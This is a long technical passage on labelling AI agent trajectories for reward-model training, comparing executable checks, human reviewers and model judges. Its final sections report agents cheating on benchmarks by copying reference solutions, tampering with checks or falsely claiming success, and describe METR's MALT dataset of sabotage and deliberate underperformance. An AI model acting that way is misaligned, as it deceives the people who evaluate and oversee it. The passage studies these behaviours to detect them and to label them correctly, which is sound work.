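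Ye and colleagues find such branches in attempts they have already sampled. They merge the attempts into a tree, treating two steps as the same if they follow the same history, take exactly the same action and lead to similar observations. They score each branch by averaging the final scores of its attempts. Two continuations from the same point form a pair if their scores differ. Building the tree adds almost no time to sampling (0.41 seconds on WebShop). AgentRM also uses trees but grows them by search, which requires new rollouts.

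To test whether the shared history matters, Ye and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on ALFWorld with each kind of pair. Its average reward was 59.7 with no pairs, 60.4 with randomly matched attempts and 61.9 with attempts that shared a history. The direction makes sense, but a 1.5-point difference between the two kinds of pair on one benchmark is weak evidence, and they trained an agent rather than a reward model.

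This method's characteristic flaw is that it can split branches where nothing important changed. Ye and colleagues' matching rule counts searches for "black usb-c cable" and "usb-c cable black" as different actions, even if they return the same results. The wording of the search then becomes a decision in the tree, and if one branch happens to contain more successes, the reward model learns to prefer that wording. Normalising the actions before merging would help.

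Few attempts pass through any one branch, so its score is also noisy. Song and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they changed ETO to compare single actions after a shared history. At ETO's usual settings, the agent's average reward on WebShop fell from 63.1 before training on pairs to 8.3. Gentler training brought it to 62.8, still slightly below where it started. They suspect that the final reward was a poor estimate of how good one action was. A developer who branches deliberately should therefore finish several rollouts from each branch before trusting the label. The ALFWorld table gives an idea of the resources this requires.

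### How easy negatives mislead

An agent that acts at random tends to repeat itself, trigger error messages and wander until it reaches the step limit. If the bad trajectories come from such an agent, the reward model can use these signs to separate good from bad without checking whether the agent did what the instruction asked. A weaker agent causes a subtler version of this problem, because its failures may differ from a stronger agent's successes in formatting or phrasing as well as in outcome.

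Suppose a reward model gives each trajectory a score of minus its number of actions, and the training data for the cable task looks like this:

| Training trajectory | Label | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent agent, run 1 | Pass | 5 | −5 |
| Competent agent, run 2 | Pass | 6 | −6 |
| Competent agent, run 3 | Pass | 7 | −7 |
| Random agent, run 1 | Fail | 12 | −12 |
| Random agent, run 2 | Fail | 14 | −14 |
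| Random agent, run 3 | Fail | 15 | −15 |

All nine pairs are in the right order, so pairwise accuracy is 100% and AUROC is 1. Even the closest pair, with 7 actions against 12, has a Bradley–Terry loss of only 0.007. Losses this small give the reward model almost no training signal for learning about colours.

Suppose two new attempts both search, open A17, choose a colour, add the cable to the cart and check out, but one chooses black and the other white. Each has five actions and scores −5, so the model gives the correct order a 50% chance of being better. The white-cable order at the start of this reference has only four actions because the agent skipped the choice of colour. It scores −4, so the model gives it a 73% chance of being better than the correct order.

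Shortcuts like this are hard to spot because they are often partly right. In one WebShop case that Ye and colleagues describe, an agent repeats incorrect actions and ends with a reward of 0. Penalizing repetition would be sensible there, but it becomes a problem when the reward model has to choose among attempts by a better agent, whose failures are short and tidy.

Chen and colleagues trained a second reward model on the same ScienceWorld pairs, but with a separate pass or fail label for each trajectory. When this model chose among the Llama 70B agent's attempts at unseen tasks, the average score was 43.3, compared with 50.6 for a single sampled attempt, so it was apparently picking worse-than-average attempts. Shortcuts in the synthetic failures could explain this, but Chen and colleagues did not look for them, and the version trained on pairs scored 57.0 with the same failures in its training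 data.

### Two tests for shortcuts

The first test is a length-only baseline. The developer checks whether shorter or longer attempts usually win in the training pairs, then applies that rule to the test pairs. Suppose the rule orders 900 of 1,000 test pairs correctly and the reward model orders 920 correctly. Despite its 92% accuracy, the reward model could be getting 891 of the 900 pairs that the rule gets right and only 29 of the other 100. Its accuracy on those 100 pairs, and on pairs of equal length, is much more informative than its total accuracy. The same test works with the number of tokens, repeated actions or error messages.

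The second test uses a classifier to guess which agent wrote each trajectory. The developer removes the agents' names, trains a small text classifier on the training tasks and runs it on the test tasks. Agents have recognisable habits, so high accuracy is not a problem in itself, but it becomes one if the agent's identity also predicts the label. To check for this, the developer scores each test trajectory by the guessed agent's pass rate on the training tasks.

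For example, suppose a strong agent passes seven of its eight attempts at a task and a weak agent passes one of eight. Pairing every success with every failure gives 64 pairs. In 49 of them the strong agent succeeded and the weak one failed, in one the weak agent succeeded and the strong one failed, and in 14 both attempts came from the same agent. A rule that always prefers the strong agent, and guesses when both attempts come from the same agent, would be right 87.5% of the time on average with no knowledge of the task. Always preferring GPT-4o would be right on every one of HPL's whole-trajectory pairs.

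A reward model that barely beats either baseline needs better data before more training. Neither test can fully rule out that the model relies on unintended clues, since a large language model may pick up a clue that a small classifier misses.

### Whose failures to use

The best argument for training on failures from the agent being judged is that the reward model will have to score those failures in use. In best-of-N, it compares several attempts by one agent, which share a style and often differ by a single mistake. Training pairs from that agent share these traits. Another agent may never make that agent's typical mistakes, and a random agent almost certainly won't make them in the same way.

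Using an agent's own failures as training data doesn't guarantee a better reward model. Chen and colleagues generated ScienceWorld data with four different models, trained a reward model on each dataset, and used each reward model to choose among attempts by a Llama 8B agent. On unseen tasks, the agent averaged 23.8 with no reward model, 24.7 with the one trained on Llama 8B's data, and 26.5 to 28.1 with the other three. One of the other three data-generating models was less than half Llama 8B's size. The experiment doesn't show that an agent's own failures are worse training data, because the differences are small and each generating model also produced the instructions and the successes.

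Data from one agent can also help train reward models for other agents. Reward models trained on Llama 70B's data improved WebShop results for two much smaller agents, raising one from 37.2 to 54.4. On ALFWorld, they raised the success rate of the much stronger GPT-4o from 82% to 84% on one set of tasks and from 90% to 95% on another. The smaller gains are to be expected, since GPT-4o already failed less often, and they are weak evidence of whether the reward model could catch GPT-4o's subtler mistakes.

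Relying on one agent's failures also has practical drawbacks. A strong agent fails rarely, so collecting its failures takes many rollouts, and its behavior changes whenever the developer updates it. A reasonable compromise is to spend most of the rollout budget on the agents to be judged and use agents of similar strength to fill the gaps, as long as every agent contributes both successes and failures. The data can still include a small share of random-agent failures, so that the reward model also learns to reject nonsense.

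## Deciding whether a trajectory succeeded

Developers can get outcome labels from executable checks, human reviewers or model judges. A check takes work to write but is easy to rerun, whereas a human reviewer has to read every trajectory. A model judge needs no code for each task, but every verdict takes at least one model call. In the largest comparison on web tasks, checks mostly erred by rejecting good runs, model judges more often erred by accepting bad ones, and two experts disagreed on about one run in ten.

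### How executable checks work

The database check for the cable task can require an exact match with a saved copy of a correct final database, or it can test a list of conditions: there is one new order, it is for a single black USB-C cable at least 2 metres long, and it costs less than 15 dollars.

The exact match would reject an agent that bought a different but equally suitable black cable. The list would accept that order, but also an agent that placed the right order and then deleted the customer's saved address, because nobody thought to list keeping the address as a condition. A sensible check tests the conditions on the order and requires the rest of the database to stay the same, apart from entries that every visit creates, such as page-view logs.

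*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides state checks for 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. For each application, a coding agent writes a module that reads the application's state from the most reliable source available, such as a browser's debugging interface, an internal database or a saved file. Each task has an average of 6.9 conditions to check. For example, one task in the reference manager Zotero is to create three nested collections, and the checks confirm that each collection exists and is inside the right parent. A run's score is the share of conditions it meets, and it succeeds only if it meets all of them. Most of the work is in writing the module, so adding checks for further tasks in the same application takes less work.

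For coding tasks, tests are the check. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each SWE-bench problem comes with two sets of tests. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the agent has fixed the issue. The other passes on the original code and should still pass afterwards, so a failure there means the agent broke something. The agent can't see either set and has to pass both. These labels take little work to produce because the maintainers of open-source projects have already written the tests, but they wrote them to check one particular change.

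### Strict checks and weak checks

Checks can reject valid solutions or accept wrong ones. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), which means at least 16% of the full benchmark is seriously flawed.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One problem is to add type hints to the diagrams drawn by Pylint, a code-analysis tool. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem, so a working solution with a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work outside the problem description. For example, one change to the mathematics library SymPy resolved three issues, and the tests cover all three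 even though the problem describes only one.

Overly specific tests can bias the labels as well as add noise, because an agent can pass them if its model has memorised the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included a parameter memorised from the release notes of the web framework Django, and the tests required that parameter. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to score code that resembles the original fix higher than other code that works equally well.

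OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Investigator agents examined the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, identified 249 broken tasks (34.1%). The 445 unflagged tasks did not get the same scrutiny, so the true number could be higher.

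The engineers named weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Both audits probably understate this problem because weak tests produce passes, while the February audit looked only at problems that o3 often failed and the July filter relied partly on traces of failed attempts.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, found cruder faults while collecting 267 tasks with existing checks. They had to drop 45, including all 37 from TerminalBench. For 35 of those, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. On SWE-bench, a report containing no test results could earn full credit, so a patch that changed nothing could pass. Weak checks also pass agents that cheat, and those runs need their own label.

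State checks have similar problems. The photo editor darktable keeps the names of tags in one database and the links between tags and photos in another. Wei and colleagues' first check looked for both in the same database, got an error, and marked four of the task's ten conditions as failed, although the agent had tagged all three photos correctly. The check should have reported that it could not run.

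Wei and colleagues found such errors by running an agent on 450 fairly simple tasks and comparing the checks' results with a model's verdicts. They traced disagreements on 76 tasks to errors in the checks, even though the modules behind them had passed their tests. An automatic repair loop fixed 68 of the 76. Agreement with human reviewers on a separate set of tasks rose from about 85% to 94%. This method can't find errors that the checks and the model share.

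### Can agents write the checks?

Writing thousands of checks by hand is impractical, so developers increasingly have agents write them. Yin and colleagues tested how well 19 models do this in the same scaffold. For each of 222 tasks, the agent received the instruction and the environment and had to write a program that returns pass or fail for any attempt. Yin and colleagues then ran the programs on a total of 4,993 attempts the agents had never seen, including reference solutions, valid alternatives, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool the check.

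All 19 models wrote checks that were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. The checks accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones, depending on the model. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, accepting 67.4% of valid solutions and rejecting 94.6% of invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly better when run in Claude Code, its developer's own scaffold, with rates of 75.8% and 90.4%. Yin and colleagues generated only one set of checks per configuration, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between accepting and rejecting is consistent.

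The kind of task mattered more than the choice among the better models. Averaged over the 19 models, the checks accepted 79.2% of valid solutions when the task was to make the right tool calls, 40.2% for code changes, and 27.7% for tasks judged by interactions or final state. These results are discouraging for labeling long agent tasks, most of which are of the last two kinds.

In the records of nine models, 88% to 96% of wrong rejections came from checks that rejected every attempt at their task. For one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a check with a list of permitted tools but left out a harmless one that looks up a customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions used that tool, so the check rejected them all. Its check for a shopping task identified office items by keyword, but the keywords did not include headphones. The check counted two office items instead of three and rejected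 all nine valid solutions.

In neither case had the agent seen its check accept a complete correct solution before the agent finished. The same was true of eight of the 16 faulty checks that Yin and colleagues examined closely. For the other eight, the agents had tested their checks only on solutions that happened to satisfy the faulty condition, so more tests of the same sort would not have helped.

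A check that rejects everything does limited damage if the developer trains on pairs, because the task yields no successes and the screen for mixed outcomes removes it. If the developer skips the screen and trains on outcome labels, every good trajectory for that task enters the training data labeled as a failure. The developer can easily prevent this by running the check on one known good solution and at least one valid alternative. CrossEnv's filter would also catch such a check.

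### Expert reviewers as the yardstick

People can recognise a valid solution that a check was not written to accept. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) therefore uses human labels to measure how often checks and model judges are wrong. Its 1,302 trajectories come from agents built on four language models and run on 351 tasks from five web benchmarks. Six web-agent researchers reviewed the screenshots, actions and written reasoning. For each trajectory, a researcher recorded whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had taken unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, and whether it had got stuck in a loop. The researchers discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed.

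The table compares the benchmarks' own rule-based checks with the most precise model judge, GPT-4o reading a text outline of the final page. Precision is the share of trajectories passed by a method that the experts also considered successful. Recall is the share of trajectories the experts considered successful that the method passed.

| Measured against expert labels | Rule-based checks | GPT-4o as judge |
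|---|---|---|
| Recall, all tasks | 55.9% | 83.1% |
| Precision, all tasks | 83.8% | 69.8% |
| Precision, WebArena (self-hosted websites) | 79.0% | 70.2% |
| Precision, VisualWebArena (tasks with images) | 85.2% | 63.0% |
| Precision, AssistantBench (live websites) | 25.0% | 77.8% |
| Precision, WorkArena (simple office tasks) | 100.0% | 94.6% |
| Precision, WorkArena++ (harder office tasks) | 83.3% | 63.0% |

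The rules rejected 44% of the runs that the experts accepted, so a reward model's training data labeled by these rules would include many good trajectories marked as failures. GPT-4o missed far fewer successes, but 30% of the runs it passed had failed, and no other judge had higher precision. The agents and judges used models from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may well do better. But the rules came from established benchmarks, and a better agent would not fix them.

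Expert labels are imperfect too. On the trajectories that the GPT-4o agent produced on WebArena, a second expert agreed with the first about success 89.3% of the time. If both experts are wrong equally often, at a rate e, and their mistakes are independent, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

2e(1 − e) = 0.107, so e ≈ 0.057

Each expert would then mislabel about 6% of trajectories. The real rate could be higher, because two people who misread an instruction in the same way still agree.

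Long coding runs are probably harder to judge. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), who build a coding assistant, describe annotation as exhausting and error-prone because each item requires reading a long record and applying several pages of criteria. They had the impression that a model judge agreed with their annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another. They call this preliminary and base it on small, informal experiments, so it is a reason to measure agreement on one's own data but not evidence that model judges can replace people.

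SWE-bench Verified also shows the limits of expert review. To create it, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems and removed those with faulty tests or unclear descriptions. The February audit still found at least 82 flawed problems among the remaining 500. Those experts reviewed tests rather than trajectories, but a reviewer of trajectories has the same difficulty deciding what an unclear task requires.

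The main drawback of human labels is the time they take. If a review takes ten minutes, labelling 10,000 trajectories once takes almost 1,700 hours. Most developers will therefore use people to audit labels from other sources rather than to label every trajectory.

### What model judges miss

A model judge receives the instruction, a list of questions and some version of the trajectory. Developers have to decide how much of the trajectory to include, since full web pages quickly fill the input. Lù and colleagues tested several versions with GPT-4o mini. Its precision was 64.5% with a screenshot of the final page, 61.5% with a text outline of that page, 62.1% with both and 60.7% with neither, so more evidence doesn't always produce better labels. The same judge was very poor at spotting side effects. Experts found them in only about 7% of the runs it flagged. Checking that nothing outside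 the task has changed is a much better way to catch them.

Wei and colleagues compared a judge against their repaired checks on 120 desktop tasks that people had also labelled. The judge first read the actions and reasoning to find the steps relevant to each condition, then looked at the screenshots from those steps and could request more.

| Agreement with human reviewers | Executable check | Model judge |
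|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks | 113 of 120 (94%) | 95 of 120 (79%) |
| Individual conditions | 97.3% | 92.2% |

A five-point gap on individual conditions became a fifteen-point gap on whole tasks because one misjudged condition can change the verdict. With seven conditions per task, 92.2% agreement per condition would give about 57% agreement on tasks if errors were independent and every error changed the verdict. The judge did better than that, perhaps because its errors clustered in a few tasks. An error on one condition also makes no difference to the verdict if the agent really failed another.

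Many of the judge's mistakes involved details that barely show on screen. In one example, the task was to type "alpha" and "beta" into adjacent spreadsheet cells, and the agent typed both words into one cell. The screenshot looks almost right, but a check that reads the file finds the error. In a terminal, the line that reports an error may have scrolled out of view.

This comparison somewhat favours checks. Wei and colleagues had excluded 17 generated tasks because code could not fully verify them. For instance, a program may find an arrow and two boxes in a diagram but be unable to tell whether the arrow visibly connects them. The result is good evidence for using checks where code can read the state, but it doesn't show that checks would do better elsewhere.

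### Making a judge harder to fool

Judges can also be misled by an agent's account of its own work. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, tried to reduce this by improving the rubric, the list of criteria in the judge's prompt. Their method, RubricForge, works as follows:

1. A judge with a general-purpose rubric grades trajectories whose true outcomes are known.
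2. A language model reads the wrong verdicts, together with the true outcomes, and writes a better rubric.
3. After many rounds, the developer keeps the rubric that agrees best with the true outcomes on a separate set of trajectories.
4. The judge applies that rubric to new tasks, with no access to the environment.

The main test used τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for shops and airlines. The true outcomes came from the benchmark's executable check, which compares the final database with a correct one. The resulting rubric has five criteria, including that the agent verify the order and fulfil the request with the user's explicit confirmation.

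Of 52 failed test trajectories, the judge wrongly passed nine with the general rubric and six with the new one. That is a third fewer, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half as many. In one of the three cases that changed, the booking tool had returned an error about the payment amount, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. On WebShop, wrong passes fell only from 23 to 22 among 47 failures.

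The new rubric's labels were still too inaccurate to train on. The judge recognised only two of the ten successful τ-bench test trajectories with either rubric, and with the new one it also passed six that had failed. The judge had only 7 billion parameters, so a stronger model might do better with the same criteria. Quinn and colleagues also tried adding four labelled trajectories to the general prompt, but this was no substitute for a better rubric, as wrong passes rose from nine to 17.

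Quinn and colleagues argue that wrong passes matter more than wrong failures, because a wrong pass can put a broken agent into service, while a wrong failure only requires another attempt. That is reasonable for testing agents but less so for training a reward model, because a wrong failure teaches the model to give good work a low score. Where successes are rare, it also removes one of the few positive examples from the training data.

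### Why so many passes can be wrong

A judge can be right about most trajectories and still be wrong about a large share of its passes. Suppose that 15% of trajectories truly succeed, and that the judge passes 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures. For 1,000 trajectories, the results are:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True successes | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| True failures | 85 | 765 | 850 |
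| Total | 205 | 795 | 1,000 |

The judge labels 88.5% of trajectories correctly, but only 120 of the 205 it passes (59%) actually succeeded. Of the trajectories it fails, 96% did fail. Its passes are less reliable because there are far more failed trajectories than successful ones. It correctly passes 80% of the 150 successes, which gives 120 correct passes, but it also wrongly passes 10% of the 850 failures, which adds 85 false ones.

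In general, if a share π of trajectories succeed and the judge passes a share s of successes and a share f of failures, then:

share of passes that are real = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

With the same judge, this share is 89% when half of the trajectories succeed but only 30% when 5% do. A judge that works well on easy tasks can therefore produce very poor labels for hard ones, even if its error rates are the same on both.

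The judge's errors carry over to preference pairs. Suppose a developer pairs the judge's passes with its failures at random, and all tasks are equally hard. In 56% of pairs, the preferred trajectory really succeeded and the rejected one really failed. In 42%, both had the same true outcome, so the pair trains the reward model to prefer whatever the judge favored. The preferred trajectory failed and the rejected one succeeded in only about 2%. The main danger is therefore that the reward model learns the judge's biases, such as favoring confident final messages.

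### Adding a second judge

Suppose a second judge has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently. If a trajectory counts as a success only when both judges pass it, 80% × 80% = 64% of the real successes remain, which is 96 trajectories. Of the failures, 10% × 10% = 1% pass both judges, or 8.5 on average. The share of real successes among the passes rises from 59% to 92%.

This loses 54 of the 150 successes, and labelling them as failures would add new errors. Discarding the trajectories on which the judges disagree is better. It would remove about 200 of the 1,000, and over 99% of the remaining trajectories labelled as failures would be real failures.

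However, independence is a strong assumption, because both judges may read the same misleading message or miss the same detail in a screenshot. The table shows what happens if the second judge passes 10% of failures overall but is more likely to pass those the first judge passed. Both judges pass 96 successes in every row.

| Chance that the second judge passes a failure that fooled the first | Failures that both pass | Share of joint passes that are real |
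|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent mistakes) | 8.5 | 92% |
| 30% | 25.5 | 79% |
| 50% | 42.5 | 69% |
| 80% | 68 | 59% |

In the last row, the second judge removes false passes and real successes at the same rate, so it leaves fewer successes without making the labels any cleaner.

Quinn and colleagues' two rubrics produced shared errors. All six failures that the judge passed with the new rubric were among the nine it passed with the general one. If the errors had been independent, only about one of the six would be expected to overlap. Requiring a pass under both rubrics would give the same labels as using the new rubric alone. This was an extreme case, since the same model applied both rubrics and one had evolved from the other, but it shows that asking the same model twice does not provide an independent check.

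A second judge built on a different model may help, though it can still be misled by the same false statement from the agent. It makes more sense to give the judges different evidence. One could read the whole trajectory and another only the tool outputs. An executable check is even more independent because it reads the environment's state directly, and it tends to make the opposite mistake of rejecting trajectories that succeeded.

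### A labelling procedure

The following procedure uses checks wherever possible and reserves people for measuring and correcting errors:

1. **List the requirements.** Before looking at any trajectory, the developer writes down what success requires and marks each requirement that a program can read from the final state. On the cable task, a program can read all of them. If the task also asked for a polite note to the seller, the tone of the note would need a judge.
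2. **Write and test the check.** It should reject the untouched starting state and several near misses, and accept a reference solution and at least one valid alternative. It also needs a third result, "could not run", so that a crash or missing file does not become a failure label.
3. **Use a judge for the rest.** The judge assesses each remaining requirement separately and sees the relevant tool outputs as well as the agent's messages. It can skip any run that has already failed a sound check. Where no check exists, the developer can add a second judge and discard disagreements.
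4. **Compare the two on a sample.** The judge also grades some runs that the check has labelled. Disagreements can reveal a faulty check, as they did for Wei and colleagues.
5. **Audit with people.** Reviewers label a random sample from each combination of label and domain without seeing the existing label.

Sampling passes and failures separately matters because passes are usually scarce. In the example of 1,000 trajectories, a random sample of 100 would contain only about 20 passes, although most of the errors are among the passes. Reviewing 50 of each is a better use of the same time. With 50 passes, an estimate of 59% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and with 200 the margin is about 7. That is precise enough to tell a poor source of labels from a good one. Failures need auditing too, because the mistakes made by strict checks are all among the failures.

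Each domain needs its own sample because an average can hide large differences. With the general rubric, Quinn and colleagues' judge wrongly passed 7 of 16 airline failures (44%) but only 2 of 36 retail failures (6%), for a pooled rate of 17%. Auditing 50 passes and 50 failures from each of four domains takes 400 reviews, or about 67 hours at ten minutes each.

Reviewers' mistakes matter when most labels are already correct. If 4% of the failure labels are wrong and a reviewer misjudges 6% of trajectories, more than half of the labels the reviewer overturns were correct. A second person should therefore review every label the first one wants to change.

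If the audit finds that many passes in a domain are wrong, the developer can improve the check or the rubric and relabel the domain. If that fails, it is usually better to leave the domain out than to train on passes that are mostly false. Each record should include the source of its label and the version of the check or rubric, so that if either is corrected later, the developer can relabel only the affected trajectories.

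## Labelling trajectories that succeed by forbidden means

An outcome label usually records whether a check passed. If the agent tampered with the check, or passed it by doing something its instructions forbade, the trajectory enters the training data as a good example. The reward model then learns to score similar trajectories highly, and an agent trained on its scores will cheat more often.

In some datasets this would affect a large share of the successes. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 passing trajectories from five benchmarks. They found that Claude Opus 4.7 cheated on 24% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it passed and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 73%, mostly by obtaining the reference solution. They count a task if any passing attempt at it involved cheating, so the share of trajectories may be lower. The rate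 then fell to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Test conditions differed between models, so these figures don't show which model is most inclined to cheat.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found that 27% to 78% of the successes reported on τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, broke procedure. These figures come from a model judge and include inaccurate statements about policy, so they overstate how often agents took forbidden actions.

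### Three ways to count a cheating run

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, had to decide how to count runs that succeeded by cheating when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold.

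| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The choice of rule changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20, and METR calls none of the three figures robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the standard rule puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting the cheating runs as successes puts it well beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably.

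Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. A developer who removes such runs from a reward model's training data could lose difficult tasks in the same way, and the data would contain no examples of cheating labelled as bad.

### A label in two parts

A better label answers two questions separately: did the agent fulfil the request, and did it use only permitted means? Suppose the instruction for the cable task also told the agent to ask the customer before paying. There are four possible combinations:

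| Request fulfilled | Means allowed | On the cable task | Pass-or-fail label | Use in preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Asks, gets approval and orders the black cable | Pass | Preferred to the other three |
| Yes | No | Orders the black cable without asking | Fail | Rejected against a clean success |
| No | Yes | Asks, gets no reply and reports that it ordered nothing | Fail | Rejected against a clean success, preferred to a run that fails on both counts |
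| No | No | Orders the white cable without asking | Fail | Rejected against a clean success or an honest failure |

It is usually best not to pair the second row with the fourth, since that would train the reward model to prefer one forbidden run over another.

The first column describes the agent's work and may differ from the check's result. An agent that copies a forbidden reference solution may have fixed the software, so its run belongs in the second row. If an agent instead alters the check so that unfinished work passes, its run belongs in the fourth row. Falsely claiming to have finished also counts as using forbidden means.

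Suppose that of eight runs, three succeed without breaking the rule, two place the correct order without asking, two fail without breaking the rule, and one orders the wrong cable, a white one, without asking. A check of the order alone passes five runs and fails three, which gives 15 pairs. In six of them, the preferred run broke the rule. The two-part label passes three runs and fails five, which also gives 15 pairs, but six of these teach the reward model to prefer a success that followed the rule to one that broke it.

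Several benchmarks combine the two marks in this way. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), which tests web agents under company policies, counts a task as "completed under policy" only if the agent finished it without violating any policy. *HarmonyGuard* (2025) writes the same rule as a product of two marks, each 0 or 1. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) reports that agents completed up to 24.3% of ST-WebAgentBench tasks, but only 15.0% under policy.

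The developer should keep both marks, because the combined label doesn't show why a run failed. The labelling scheme in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) also records whether the agent confessed to cheating or concealed it, and whether the task was fair. Fairness matters because an agent can't follow a rule it wasn't given. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) lists each task's possible harmful outcomes before any run, to avoid inventing rules afterwards.

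### Should an honest failure outrank a dishonest success?

The two-part label doesn't determine whether an honest failure is better than a success achieved by forbidden means. Pass-or-fail labels treat the two as equal, but a preference pair requires ranking one above the other.

An honest failure is preferable partly because the customer knows the work isn't done and can try again. When an agent succeeds by forbidden means, the customer may not notice the violation, and its side effects may be hard to undo.

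Training incentives point the same way. Suppose a task is beyond the agent's honest ability, so it can either fail honestly, for a score of 0, or cheat. The reward model misses one cheating run in ten and gives it a score of 1. If it gives the other nine a score of 0, cheating earns 0.1 on average and honesty earns nothing, so reinforcement learning favours cheating. The two options break even when detected cheating scores c, where:

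0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × c = 0, so c ≈ −0.11

Detected cheating has to score clearly below an honest failure. The pressure to cheat is probably strongest on hard tasks. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), which studied when training on checkable rewards teaches a model to bluff, found that models better at producing checkable answers bluffed less.

The main objection to rewarding honest failure is that it can teach agents to give up. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, scores compliance with prohibitions separately from completion, so an agent that did nothing would comply perfectly. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) therefore does not count inaction or needless refusal as safe completion. Refusing a harmful request is different from giving up, and Wang and colleagues' benchmark has separate pairs for it.

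Rules also differ in importance. Many customers would rather the agent order the right cable without the final confirmation than order nothing, but they would not want it to pay with someone else's card.

When one trajectory succeeds by forbidden means and another fails honestly, a sensible policy is to prefer the honest failure if the breach was serious or concealed and the failed attempt made a reasonable effort. If the breach was minor or the agent in the failed attempt gave up early, the developer can leave the pair out of the training data. A clean success should always rank above both.

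### Finding out which means the agent used

Labelling how an agent passed a check takes more work than reading the check's result. Luo and colleagues first run an automatic scan for signs of cheating. A model judge then reads the trajectory, the scan's flags, the check's output and the submitted work, and labels the pass as legitimate, unearned or an unearned violation. A second judge looks for reasons to overturn that label, and another model settles disagreements.

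A trajectory counts as a violation only if there is evidence of a specific bypass or misrepresentation, of intent, and of relevance to the grade. One agent wrote working tests but put them in a new file when the grading criteria required an existing one. It should not have passed, but nothing suggested that it cheated. Requiring intent makes sense in an audit that accuses a model of cheating, but intent matters less for reward-model data, because an agent that pays without permission harms the customer even if it only overlooked the instruction.

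Two authors independently labelled 39 trajectories and gave the same three-way label to 31 of them. The judges matched that label on all 31. This is encouraging, but the eight they disagreed on were probably the harder cases.

*BenchShield* (2026) gave a model the task, the trajectory and the recorded outcome, and asked whether the agent had cheated. The model missed 65% of the cheating runs and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the others, which is worse than guessing. The trajectory shows what the agent tried, but determining whether the attempt affected the grade may also require the check's source code, a record of how the check reached its result and the environment's configuration.

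### MALT

METR (2025) built MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a collection of 10,919 trajectories from 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. It released 7,179 of them publicly and held back the rest, whose tasks are not public. The full collection includes:

| Kind of run | Number |
|---|---|
| Unprompted attempts to bypass or ignore the task's constraints | 103 |
| Unprompted runs in which the agent gave up with ample resources left | 32 |
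| Unprompted runs in which the agent reasoned about aspects of the task, such as whether it was an evaluation | 15 |
| Other unprompted behaviour, such as hard-coded answers | 34 |
| Prompted or edited runs that show deliberate underperformance, sabotage or selective refusal | 1,505 |
| Runs that reviewers confirmed as benign | 1,014 |
| Runs that METR presumed benign without a full review | 8,229 |

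METR found the unprompted cheating through unusual scores, keyword searches and automatic classification, and a person reviewed every case before it entered the dataset. Prompting models to cheat worked poorly. To produce examples of deliberate underperformance, METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to do worse than it could, and another model then removed mentions of those instructions from the reasoning. METR edited all the other reasoning in the same way, so that signs of editing would not distinguish the prompted runs.

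Contractors and METR staff reviewed 2,690 runs in total. METR estimates that 6% of the runs it presumed benign have the wrong label.

METR then used language models to score the reviewed runs for signs of bad behaviour. The best detector reached an AUROC of 0.96 for cheating and 0.91 for deliberate underperformance. At a threshold that flagged 5% of benign runs, it caught 87% of the cheating runs and 78% of the underperforming ones. Hiding the agent's reasoning made little difference to detecting cheating but made underperformance harder to detect. The detector also missed some blatant cases. It gave a suspicion score of zero to one run in which the agent tampered with the measurement of its own speed.

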